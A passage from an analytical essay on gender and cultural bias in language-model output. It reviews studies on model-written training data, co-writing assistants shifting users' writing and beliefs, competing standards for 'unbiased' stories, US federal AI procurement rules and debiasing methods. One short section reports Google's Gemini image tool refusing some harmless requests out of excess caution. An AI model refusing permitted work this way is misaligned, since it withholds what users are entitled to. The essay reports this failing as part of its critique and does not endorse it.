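Reading the training examples won't always reveal the cause, however. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned several models on answers that were acceptable in their original setting. The models' failure rates on a gender-equality test rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, because they applied the same behaviour where it was inappropriate. The data caused the bias in this experiment, but someone who checked each example for sexism could have approved them all.

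### When model-written text becomes training data

The 2021 argument ends with a feedback loop in which models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Developers and researchers now generate such text on purpose as training data, so the loop no longer depends on a crawler finding it by accident.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) examined data written by language models. They recreated part of a well-known dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each photo caption in the original, paid workers had written one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak gave the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and obtained more than 130,000 training examples from each.

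They then ranked the words that appeared with "man", "woman" and similar terms by the logarithm of lift, the measure used in *StereoTales*. The human-written sentences linked women with lipstick and knitting, and men with wrestling and poker. GPT-4 linked women with dresses and baking, and men with suits and football. Mistral linked women with babies and sewing, and men with boxing. The models' sentences shared few words with the human ones, so the models had not simply memorised the original dataset.

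Some associations went against the pattern. Llama and Mistral, for instance, were unusually likely to use "scientist" when a caption mentioned a woman. The results for race were unclear, partly because the models mentioned race much less often than the workers did. The rankings also include words that appeared with a gendered term as few as three times, so they show which associations were distinctive, not how common they were. Proebsting and Poliak showed that stereotypes get into model-written datasets, but they did not train a new chatbot to see whether it would inherit them.

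If models were trained on text written by earlier models, the loop could preserve a stereotype or strengthen it. Suppose 80% of the nurses in the training text are women. If each model reproduces that share exactly, it stays at 80%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. A second model, trained only on that output and sampled in the same way, would make more than 99% of its nurses women. Mixing in human text reduces this effect. If half of each model's training text is human-written, the share of women among nurses in the combined training text levels off at about 89%, though almost 99% of the nurses in the model's own stories would be women.

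The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that models over-represent what is already common in their training text, so a model that learns from another's output may end up with an exaggerated version of that model's biases.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) directly tested the effect of repeatedly training a model on its own text. They first trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training text for the next round, for five rounds. In some runs, it continued from the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, so about half of each text was machine-written. In others, it wrote the whole biography after seeing three real examples. The researchers either kept training the same model or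 went back to an earlier version each time.

After every round, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each person, such as attorney and paralegal. For each profession c, the researchers subtracted the model's accuracy for women from its accuracy for men to get a difference dᴄ. They combined the 28 differences into one score:

- gap = √(average of dᴄ²)

Squaring stops a difference in favour of men in one profession from cancelling out a difference in favour of women in another. The gap was 13.2 points after the initial training on human text.

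| Text used in later rounds | After one more round | Highest | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Continued openings, same model | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies, same model | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continued openings, earlier version each time | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, earlier version each time | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

All 20 scores after training on model-written text were higher than any score with human text alone. In the run with the largest final gap, the model's advantage for male over female attorneys grew from about 21 points to 49. A developer could have missed the early warning because the models' scores on a general knowledge exam had barely changed after the first round.

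The evidence that bias compounds from round to round is weaker. Much of the increase came in the first round, and after that the gap rose clearly in two runs, barely changed in one and fell in another. In the run where it fell, the model's exam score had dropped to 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve. A model that guesses will treat men and women more alike, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the model had become fair.

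Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that using larger models or filtering the generated text could change the result. Their test also measures how well a model recognises people's jobs, not what it writes about them. The experiment shows that the loop is a risk in a small model that learns almost entirely from recent machine-written text, but it doesn't show how much of the bias in current chatbots comes from the loop.

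### Do models still lock in old attitudes?

Bender and colleagues thought that retraining would be too expensive to keep up with social change. Developers now replace their models often, and OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra between 2025 and 2026. But a new version may reuse older pretraining, and it isn't necessarily less biased. OpenAI's test with users' names showed no clear improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

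The web text in a fresh crawl is also fairly recent. Dodge and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive had first saved each of a million pages from C4, and estimated that 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, the year of the crawl. The method is rough because the archive sometimes saves a page long after its publication and had no record of about a third of the pages. Attitudes can still change a lot in eight years. The #MeToo movement spread widely only in late 2017, so much of C4 probably predates it.

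Post-training can move a model away from older text, as the growing share of women in OLMo 3's stories shows. The link between women and secretarial work remained, but that doesn't prove value-lock, because most secretaries are still women. A better test would use wording that has changed, such as the use of "male nurse", and compare a model's writing with human writing from before and after the change.

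Model-written training data could bring value-lock back in another form. The version of GPT-4 that Proebsting and Poliak used dates from June 2023. If a developer added its sentences to a new collection today, they would count as recent text but carry associations that GPT-4 had learned from older writing.

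## Does biased text change the people who read it or write with it?

Bender and colleagues predicted that readers would absorb stereotypes from model-written text and then discriminate. A model can also change what its users write without changing what they believe. Changes in belief, in treatment of others and in writing each need separate evidence, since a student may accept a stereotyped phrase to finish an essay without believing the stereotype or treating anyone differently. Experiments have produced short-term versions of all three effects, but mostly with systems that researchers had deliberately made biased.

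### What people write

*Contaminated Collaboration* provides the most direct evidence on gender. In the study, 123 university students, mostly men, each wrote a career plan for an invented graduate. Each student worked from one of four biographies, which came in male and female versions that were otherwise identical. Forty students had no AI, 41 used a neutral assistant, and 42 used an assistant instructed to steer men and women towards stereotyped jobs without saying so. Both assistants ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Students with an assistant had to send it at least three requests, but they wrote the final text themselves.

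The researchers used Wan and Chang's classifier to measure the share of agentic sentences. They also counted a recommended job as stereotypical if more than 60% of US workers in that job are the same sex as the graduate.

| Assistance | Agentic sentences about men | Agentic sentences about women | Job matched the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45.0% |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 39.0% |
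| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 71.4% |

The gap between men and women was 24 points with the biased assistant and 3 points with the neutral one. When the model wrote essays by itself, the gaps were 34 and 2 points. About two-thirds of the added bias therefore carried over into the students' essays, although with so few essays the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to all. Students with the biased assistant gave women a stereotypically female job in 70% of essays, compared with 15% with the neutral one. None of them reported noticing anything unusual.

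The researchers interpret the job choices as a shift in the students' own judgment. But a student could have taken the assistant's suggestion without believing it, and the study didn't measure beliefs about men and women.

The neutral assistant may have reduced the students' own bias, since the gap was 12 points without AI. However, that reduction could be due to chance, and it came almost entirely from less agentic language about men. The neutral model also favored stereotypically male occupations, recommending them for 67.5% of both men and women in the essays it wrote by itself. Students who used it made similar recommendations, choosing such occupations for 62% of men and 60% of women. The researchers attribute this to a male default in the model, though the four biographies may have suited such jobs.

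Single-word suggestions, like those above a phone keyboard, seem to have less influence. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) analysed short stories by 414 people, each of whom wrote seven on a phone. Seventy-four people had no suggestions. The others had suggestions from a language model set to suggest either stereotyped or counter-stereotyped details, and the setting varied from story to story. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one.

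| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Stereotyped suggestions made no statistically significant difference. The ratio for presidents more than doubled, but female presidents were so rare that a few stories could account for the change. People already wrote mostly about men, so the suggestions could add little to the stereotype. Counter-stereotyped suggestions had a clearer effect, but men still outnumbered women in all three roles. Writers were also less likely to accept a suggestion that would make the detective a woman.

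These results don't necessarily contradict those from the career essays, because a chatbot can supply whole paragraphs and propose a job, while a keyboard offers one word at a time. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions writers expressed.

### Indian writers and American style

A model can also change people's writing when nobody has told it to be biased. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for leave. GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour any culture, gave suggestions of up to ten words to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans. The first food it suggested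 to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The researchers measured how similar the texts were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. To find out which group's writing had changed, they compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. Suggestions brought the Indians' writing slightly closer to the Americans' usual style (by 0.22 standard deviations) and the Americans' writing slightly closer to the Indians' (by 0.12).

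A classifier's accuracy at identifying a writer's country also fell, from 90.6% to 83.5% overall and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails, which gave writers no need to mention food or festivals. Correcting grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since the suggestions didn't significantly reduce errors in the Indian texts. The content sometimes became more generic. One unassisted essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an assisted one described a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

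The evidence is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Each text appears in dozens of comparisons, so thousands of similarity scores come from only 118 people. GPT-4o also wrote about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', so some of the similarity is the same model's prose appearing in both. The study doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed, or that the Indians still wrote differently once the suggestions stopped. Nearly the same share of Indians wrote about Christmas with suggestions (five of 36) as without them (three of 24).

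### What people believe

Writing with an opinionated assistant can change the views that people state afterwards. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and their posts and their answers in a later survey shifted towards that side.

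Mor Naaman and his team found a similar effect for issues such as the death penalty, in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the model's position on a five-point scale. People who accepted none of its suggestions also moved, so copying can't be the whole explanation. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning participants that the AI could make mistakes didn't prevent the effect.

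But opinions about policy may be easier to change than stereotypes. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested stereotypes in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose traits that fitted their first impressions. Without advice, they tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. They then judged new faces with advice that they believed came from an AI.

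In two of the experiments, the advice was a description of about 30 words that GPT-3.5 wrote from traits the researchers supplied. Stereotyped descriptions increased the participants' bias, and counter-stereotyped ones reversed it. In the first of the two, the participants' choices were about half as biased as the stereotyped descriptions. But the advice stayed on the screen while they chose, so the result shows that people follow biased advice but doesn't show whether they go on believing it.

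A lasting change would have to appear in judgments people make without the AI's answer in front of them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this by showing people sets of 12 faces and asking whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. After answering, participants saw the response of an AI that called about 65% of sets sad, although the correct share was half. Participants called 50% of sets sad at the start and 61% by the last of six rounds, even though they always gave their first answer before seeing the AI's.

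Glickman and Sharot also tested a social stereotype, using pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the Stable Diffusion pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share hardly changed. Participants were tested soon after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out how long the effect lasts.

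Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments with a simulated medical task. People who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it was removed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case study in which clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions changed how they made decisions, apparently without meaning to. People can therefore learn a bias from a machine and keep it for at least a short time. But these were diagnostic tasks, and they don't show that a stereotype in a story stays with its reader for weeks.

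### How people treat others

Wording can affect how much someone is willing to pay a job candidate. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) studied this with 672 people and two closely matched CVs for a financial analyst job, one for "Jennifer" and one for "John". As participants wrote their evaluations from memory, an assistant suggested phrases. The phrases for John were always neutral, while those for Jennifer were neutral, stereotyped ("warm and friendly") or counter-stereotyped ("analytical and logical approach").

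The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* reports that participants offered Jennifer a significantly lower salary than John when the suggestions were neutral or stereotyped. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions were counter-stereotyped. Participants were then more likely to trust Jennifer to lead a difficult project but less likely to say they would enjoy working with her, which fits earlier findings that people penalise women for seeming assertive.

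This shows that a few suggested phrases can change a simulated decision, but the clearest evidence is for phrases that counter a stereotype. Participants offered Jennifer less even with neutral suggestions, so the warm phrases alone can't explain her lower salary in the stereotyped group. Evidence of harm is stronger when a system recommends whom to hire, which is a much more direct influence than a story about a gentle female nurse. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, although without AI they chose equally across groups.

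The claim that such stories lead readers to discriminate is still inferred from research on human-written media. Baumler and Daumé cite studies that found female characters underrepresented in children's books and fairy tales, and earlier work concluding that what children read shapes their attitudes and behaviour. A model's bedtime stories could plausibly have similar effects. Glickman and Sharot suspect that children may adopt an AI system's biases more readily than adults do, but they did not test children.

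### Are ordinary differences large enough to matter?

Most of these experiments used much stronger bias than the average differences between stories for sons and daughters. When the biased assistant in *Contaminated Collaboration* wrote alone, agentic sentences were more than twice as common in essays about men as in essays about women. In Muthukumarana and colleagues' bedtime stories, agency words were only 8.5% more common for sons. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that such a small difference would affect a child who also hears from parents, teachers and television. In the test with human raters, judgments of agency had little relation to the word counts, which supports this doubt.

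People can be influenced by a bias without noticing it, as the students were. But the bias they missed was large, so this doesn't show that a tiny one has any effect.

Another reply to the sceptic, made in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, is that a small bias can matter when it is repeated across billions of interactions. The paper adds that a typical effect in psychology is also small, with a correlation of perhaps 0.10 after correcting for the tendency to publish larger results. This is a good reason not to dismiss small effects on people. But a difference in word counts is not itself an effect on readers, and the number of readers matters only if the text affects some of them.

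The sceptic's argument is weaker for larger patterns. In OLMo 3's stories, secretaries were far more likely than carpenters to be women, a skew that readers could easily notice. That skew is closer in strength to the one in the pictures of financial managers that shifted people's choices, although those people saw images rather than text and were tested almost immediately afterwards.

Very small effects would also be hard to detect. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two equal groups. An experiment needs about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about 6,300 in each group to detect one of 0.05 standard deviations. None of these experiments was large enough to detect the smaller difference reliably. They also didn't compare people who had spent months reading ordinary model-written stories with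 people who had read more balanced ones.

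## What would unbiased text look like?

A developer who wants to reduce bias in stories about nurses has to decide how many of the nurses should be women. People who agree that the current stories are biased may still want different numbers. They can choose from at least five standards: equal numbers of men and women, a match to real statistics, a match to the user's own culture, no change in the story when a social cue in the prompt changes, and no mention of gender at all. Each sounds fair by itself, but a model that meets one will often fail another.

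### A hundred nurses

Women made up 87.8% of registered nurses in the United States in 2024, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*. Suppose American parents ask a model for 100 stories about a nurse without specifying the nurse's sex.

| Standard | Female nurses in 100 stories |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers | About 50 |
| Match to real statistics | About 88 |
| Match to the user's culture | About 88 for American users, a different number elsewhere |
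| No change with a social cue | Any number, if it is the same for every kind of user |
| No mention of gender | None, and no male nurses either |

The first two differ by more than chance variation can explain. A model that picked the nurse's sex by tossing a fair coin would make roughly 40 to 60 of the nurses women in 95% of such collections, and one that matched the US nursing workforce would make roughly 82 to 94 of them women.

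The case for equal numbers is that bedtime stories don't have to match the workforce, and that a boy who hears 88 stories about female nurses may decide the job isn't for him. The case for real statistics is that they give developers a target that doesn't depend on their own opinions, and that an even split would give children a false idea of who works in hospitals. But developers would still have to choose which country and year to match. Discrimination may also have partly shaped the workforce, in which case stories that match it would reproduce the results of that discrimination.

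One way to choose the country is to match the user's culture. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* that the share of women in an occupation varies around the world. If 60% of nurses in some country were women, users there would get about 60 female nurses in 100 stories. However, "culture" can also mean what people believe. If nearly everyone in that country thought of nursing as women's work, a model that matched their beliefs would reproduce the stereotype by making nearly every nurse a woman.

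The fourth standard, that text shouldn't change with a social cue, is the one researchers test with matched prompts. It is the easiest to check, but it doesn't specify how many nurses should be women, so a model that made every nurse female for every user would pass. It also conflicts with matching the user's culture, because a model that switched from 88 female nurses in 100 to 60 when the user mentioned a country would be responding to a social cue. A country does seem relevant to who works in its hospitals in a way that a user's first name isn't, but someone still has to decide which cues should matter before running the test.

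A model can avoid mentioning gender by calling the nurse "they" or by letting the nurse tell the story. This standard removes the stereotype from the text, but readers may still picture a woman.

The models that Menz and colleagues tested in late 2023 and early 2024 met none of the standards that specify what share of nurses should be women. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, each wrote 500 stories about nurses, 500 about doctors and 500 about surgeons. The nurse was "she" in 98% of GPT-4's stories and 100% of the other models'. To match the US workforce, a model would have to make the nurse a man in roughly one story in eight. The models also rarely avoided gender, as only 91 of the 6,000 attempts across all three jobs lacked a clear "he" or "she".

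A model can meet a target for the share of women in its stories and still link certain traits to men. Given plain requests, GPT-3.5 wrote about a woman in exactly half of its doctor stories. But when the prompt asked for an "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic" doctor or surgeon, fewer than 12% of the characters were women in every model. At least 92% of nurses were women, whatever personality or level of seniority the prompt gave them. An auditor who checked only the plain requests would have judged GPT-3.5's doctors balanced and missed how few of its arrogant doctors were women.

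### More women, in the same order

Newer models also write about women more often than an equal split or real statistics would predict. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write openings for stories about characters with given occupations. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations. Software inferred the main character's gender from the name, and its results matched human labels in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories checked.

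For 35 occupations, at least 80% of the stories were about women, while only 5 occupations had as large a share about men. The 35 included jobs that people see as gender-neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer. The share of men in the stories was, on average, 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in US labour statistics, depending on the model.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most female to most male. They compared each model's ranking with one based on labour statistics and another based on people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. Their measure, Kendall's tau, looks at every possible pair of occupations:

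- tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

All ten models' job rankings were closer to the ratings than to the statistics. The average tau was 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the statistics. Ignoring ties, this means that a model agreed with the ratings on which of two jobs was more female about 82% of the time, and with the statistics about 78% of the time. The models therefore kept the stereotyped order, but this is only modest evidence that they followed beliefs instead of reality, because the ratings and the statistics rank jobs similarly. The ratings also date from 2003, twenty years before the labour statistics.

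A model can raise the share of women in every job without changing how the jobs rank by that share. Suppose it raises the share from 88% to 99% for nurses, from 40% to 75% for lawyers and from 5% to 30% for carpenters. Nurses are still the most likely to be women, and carpenters the least likely.

A model can meet one standard for unbiased text and fail another. In OpenAI's 2024 test, GPT-4o treated users with male and female names almost alike, but in the stories it wrote for Chen and colleagues' study, the share of men was on average 19 percentage points lower than in the real workforce.

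Chen and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for the shortage of women in older text. They point to GPT-2 XL, which predates today's post-training and made 82% of its main characters men. GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. The comparison of OLMo 3 before and after post-training is better evidence, and it also showed more women afterwards. But neither comparison shows that developers intended the change.

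Whether the models overcorrect also depends on the standard. They write too many women compared with either equal numbers or the US workforce. Someone who thinks new stories should make up for generations of books about men might not object, but even that person should be dissatisfied with the ranking of occupations, because carpentry still looks like a man's job compared with nursing.

### Leaving gender out

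Models often avoid giving animal characters a gender, but when they do give one, they nearly always choose "he". In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models write up to three sentences continuing a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. The models produced 23,800 stories across seven animals and four settings. Finkley and colleagues compared these with stories by 1,327 people who had answered a nearly identical request.

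The last column of the table leaves out the neutral stories and gives the share of the remaining characters who were female.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
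| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Overall, 57.2% of the models' stories met the standard of not mentioning gender. The rest fell far short of the standard of equal numbers, with 9,673 male characters and 513 female ones. Bears were female in only 8 of 3,400 stories, and all nine of Mistral's female characters were cats.

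Finkley and colleagues report that people were six times as likely as the models to write a female animal. But the people's stories were all set at a river, and the models' share of female characters was slightly higher in their own river stories, at 2.8%. In the fairer comparison, between river stories only, people wrote female animals nearly five times as often. Male animals were only about a fifth rarer in the models' river stories than in the people's, and neutral characters had mostly taken the place of female ones. The people were readers of The Pudding, an online magazine of data journalism, so they may not write like the general public.

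Finkley and colleagues argue that relying on neutrality can make gender bias worse and contribute to the erasure of women. Their results give this claim uncertain support. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, but its mix of gendered characters was also the closest to the human one. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were the least neutral and wrote hardly any female animals. The researchers also didn't test the effect of making a model more or less neutral. The study does show that neutrality can hide a strong male default. Mistral avoided gender second most often, but it wrote just nine female characters in 4,200 stories.

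The neutral stories did little for non-binary people either. Only two used "they" for a single animal, while the others used "it" or repeated a phrase like "the pig". That is natural for a pig, but calling a nurse "it" would be insulting. Finkley and colleagues recommend that developers spread characters more evenly across genders and keep neutral characters as one option among several.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which wrote too many women in stories about workers and almost no female characters in stories about animals. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have focused less on them than on doctors or flight attendants. If that is right, post-training may have changed the stories that auditors usually test and left an older bias in place in others. The models may also have learned this bias from children's books. Earlier research found that human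 female characters became more common in such books during the twentieth century, but female animals did not.

### When Google's image generator overcorrected

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reported that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" after the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures.

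In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong". The tool had also become too cautious, he wrote, and refused some harmless requests.

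The mistake was to apply one standard to every request. Raghavan's rule was to show variety when the user doesn't specify the person, and otherwise to follow the details or historical setting the user gives. For text, this would allow an even split between men and women in bedtime stories about an unnamed nurse, real statistics in a description of the American nursing workforce, and period detail in a story about a hospital in 1850. This seems more sensible than a single standard, but it doesn't settle the argument, because a teacher who asks for "a realistic story about a typical nurse" could reasonably expect either a woman or a random choice of gender.

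### Two political views of neutrality

Bender and colleagues argue that developers cannot stay neutral by leaving a model as it is. They warn that treating web text as representative of all humanity risks perpetuating dominant viewpoints and making existing inequality seem natural. They also argue that building a definition of a contested idea, such as inappropriate sexual remarks, into software is "necessarily political", even when the developers choose to keep things as they were.

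In the nurse example, a developer who leaves nearly every nurse female has accepted a result, just as one who trains the model towards an even split has. However, the argument doesn't establish what share of nurses should be female. If every option is political, so is the even split, and people who dislike a company's choice may ask why its staff should make it.

President Trump's administration takes the opposite view, that correction brings ideology into the model. Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025 and promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes".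 Its definition of DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating "racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The order's first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits the complaints about Gemini. Another example is a model that declined to make images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races. That fails the no-change standard, so anyone who uses matched prompts to look for bias against minorities should count it as bias too.

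Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and to prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user's prompt elicits them or the user can readily see them. The order applies only to what the government buys, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

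These principles don't settle how many fictional nurses should be women. A bedtime story isn't a request for facts, so the first principle hardly applies. Under the second, a company that deliberately trained its model towards 50 women in 100 might be manipulating sexual representation. A company whose model wrote 98 because of its training text would probably not be, although 98 is also further from the real workforce than 88. The second principle depends on intention, and the two sides differ most on this point, because Bender and colleagues regard knowingly keeping the 98 as a choice too.

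Disclosure could ease the conflict. The order lets companies meet the neutrality principle by publishing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or test results. A company that disclosed its preference for an even split might therefore comply. Bender and colleagues also want developers to document their choices, though for a different reason.

Some people who dislike DEI still don't support the order. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI models is "really just unworkable". He expected AI companies to change their models' output to suit whoever was in power. If he is right, the way nurses are portrayed in a model's stories could change with each election, without any agreement on what is fair.

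### From the order to contracts

On 11 December 2025, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), published the office's guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It requires agencies to put both principles into every new contract for a language model, update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026, and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memo repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the order's words "such as DEI", though the order still contains them. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

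Vought's memo requires sellers to provide, at minimum, an acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card, user materials and a way to send feedback. Agencies that want more can ask how the developer trained the model and tested it for bias. As an example of such a test, the memo gives a set of paired prompts on political topics, which is the matched-prompt method with politics as the cue. The memo sets no pass mark and doesn't specify how a model should portray men and women.

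Both the order and the guidance were still in effect in October 2026, but agencies have applied them differently. The Department of Energy (2026) sent out instructions for its own contracts in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language.

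The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened its AI contract clause after companies objected. Critics of the summer draft included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on 19 October. It drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and nearly every mention of "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty.

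The agency can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in a model's output. To apply that rule to a hundred stories about nurses, a contractor would first have to know whether the government's baseline was 50 female nurses, 88 or some other number.

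## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce bias in the training text, during post-training or while the model writes. Methods used at each stage have reduced bias on some measure. But most trials used multiple-choice questions or pairs of sentences rather than stories or letters, and in many trials something else got worse.

### Selecting the training text

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document. Testing this properly would mean pretraining one model on a selected collection and another on an ordinary one, then comparing the stories they write. The closest trial, reported in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), was much smaller. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on online comments that people had labelled as nontoxic. They then had it continue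 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in what they call White-Aligned English, and raters compared its continuations with the original model's.

The retrained model wrote less toxic text, and raters found it no less fluent. But the model tended to change the subject when continuing tweets in African American English. One tweet described confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, and the model continued it with "in a dress because I'm in my 60s, but my husband had".

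Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels. People who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in comments labelled toxic. Removing those comments also removes dialect and mentions of minorities, much as the blocklist did in C4. GPT-2 is long out of date. Newer models still tend to be biased towards standard English, but nobody has shown that filtering is the reason.

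### Swapping the group

Another way to change the data is counterfactual augmentation, which adds a copy of each sentence with the group swapped. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, swapped pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". For example, the method keeps "the woman cleaned the kitchen" and adds "the man cleaned the kitchen". If 90 sentences about nurses use "she" and 10 use "he", the enlarged collection has 100 of each. The method is therefore meant to equalize the numbers, whatever the proportions in the real workforce.

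Swapping gendered words makes some sentences incoherent. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example of a text about Elizabeth in which "she" and "queen" would become "he" and "king". Lu and colleagues avoid this by leaving gendered words alone when they refer to a named person. But then a nurse called Lily always remains "she", and the model can still learn the stereotype from names. *It's All in the Name* swaps the names too, matching each first name with one for the other sex.

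Grammar also causes errors when software swaps gendered words. "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", so the software has to replace "her" in two ways. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that 22 of 500 swapped sentences (4.4%) were wrong, including one that called the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia "she". The task is harder in languages where other words must agree with the noun. In Spanish, turning "el enfermero cansado" (the tired male nurse) into "la enfermera cansada" changes all three words. To avoid this problem in translation data, *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) swaps the English sentence and then has a model translate it.

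Researchers were still refining the method in 2026. Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns instead of adding swapped copies, so their pronoun experiment isn't a test of it.

### Training on preferences

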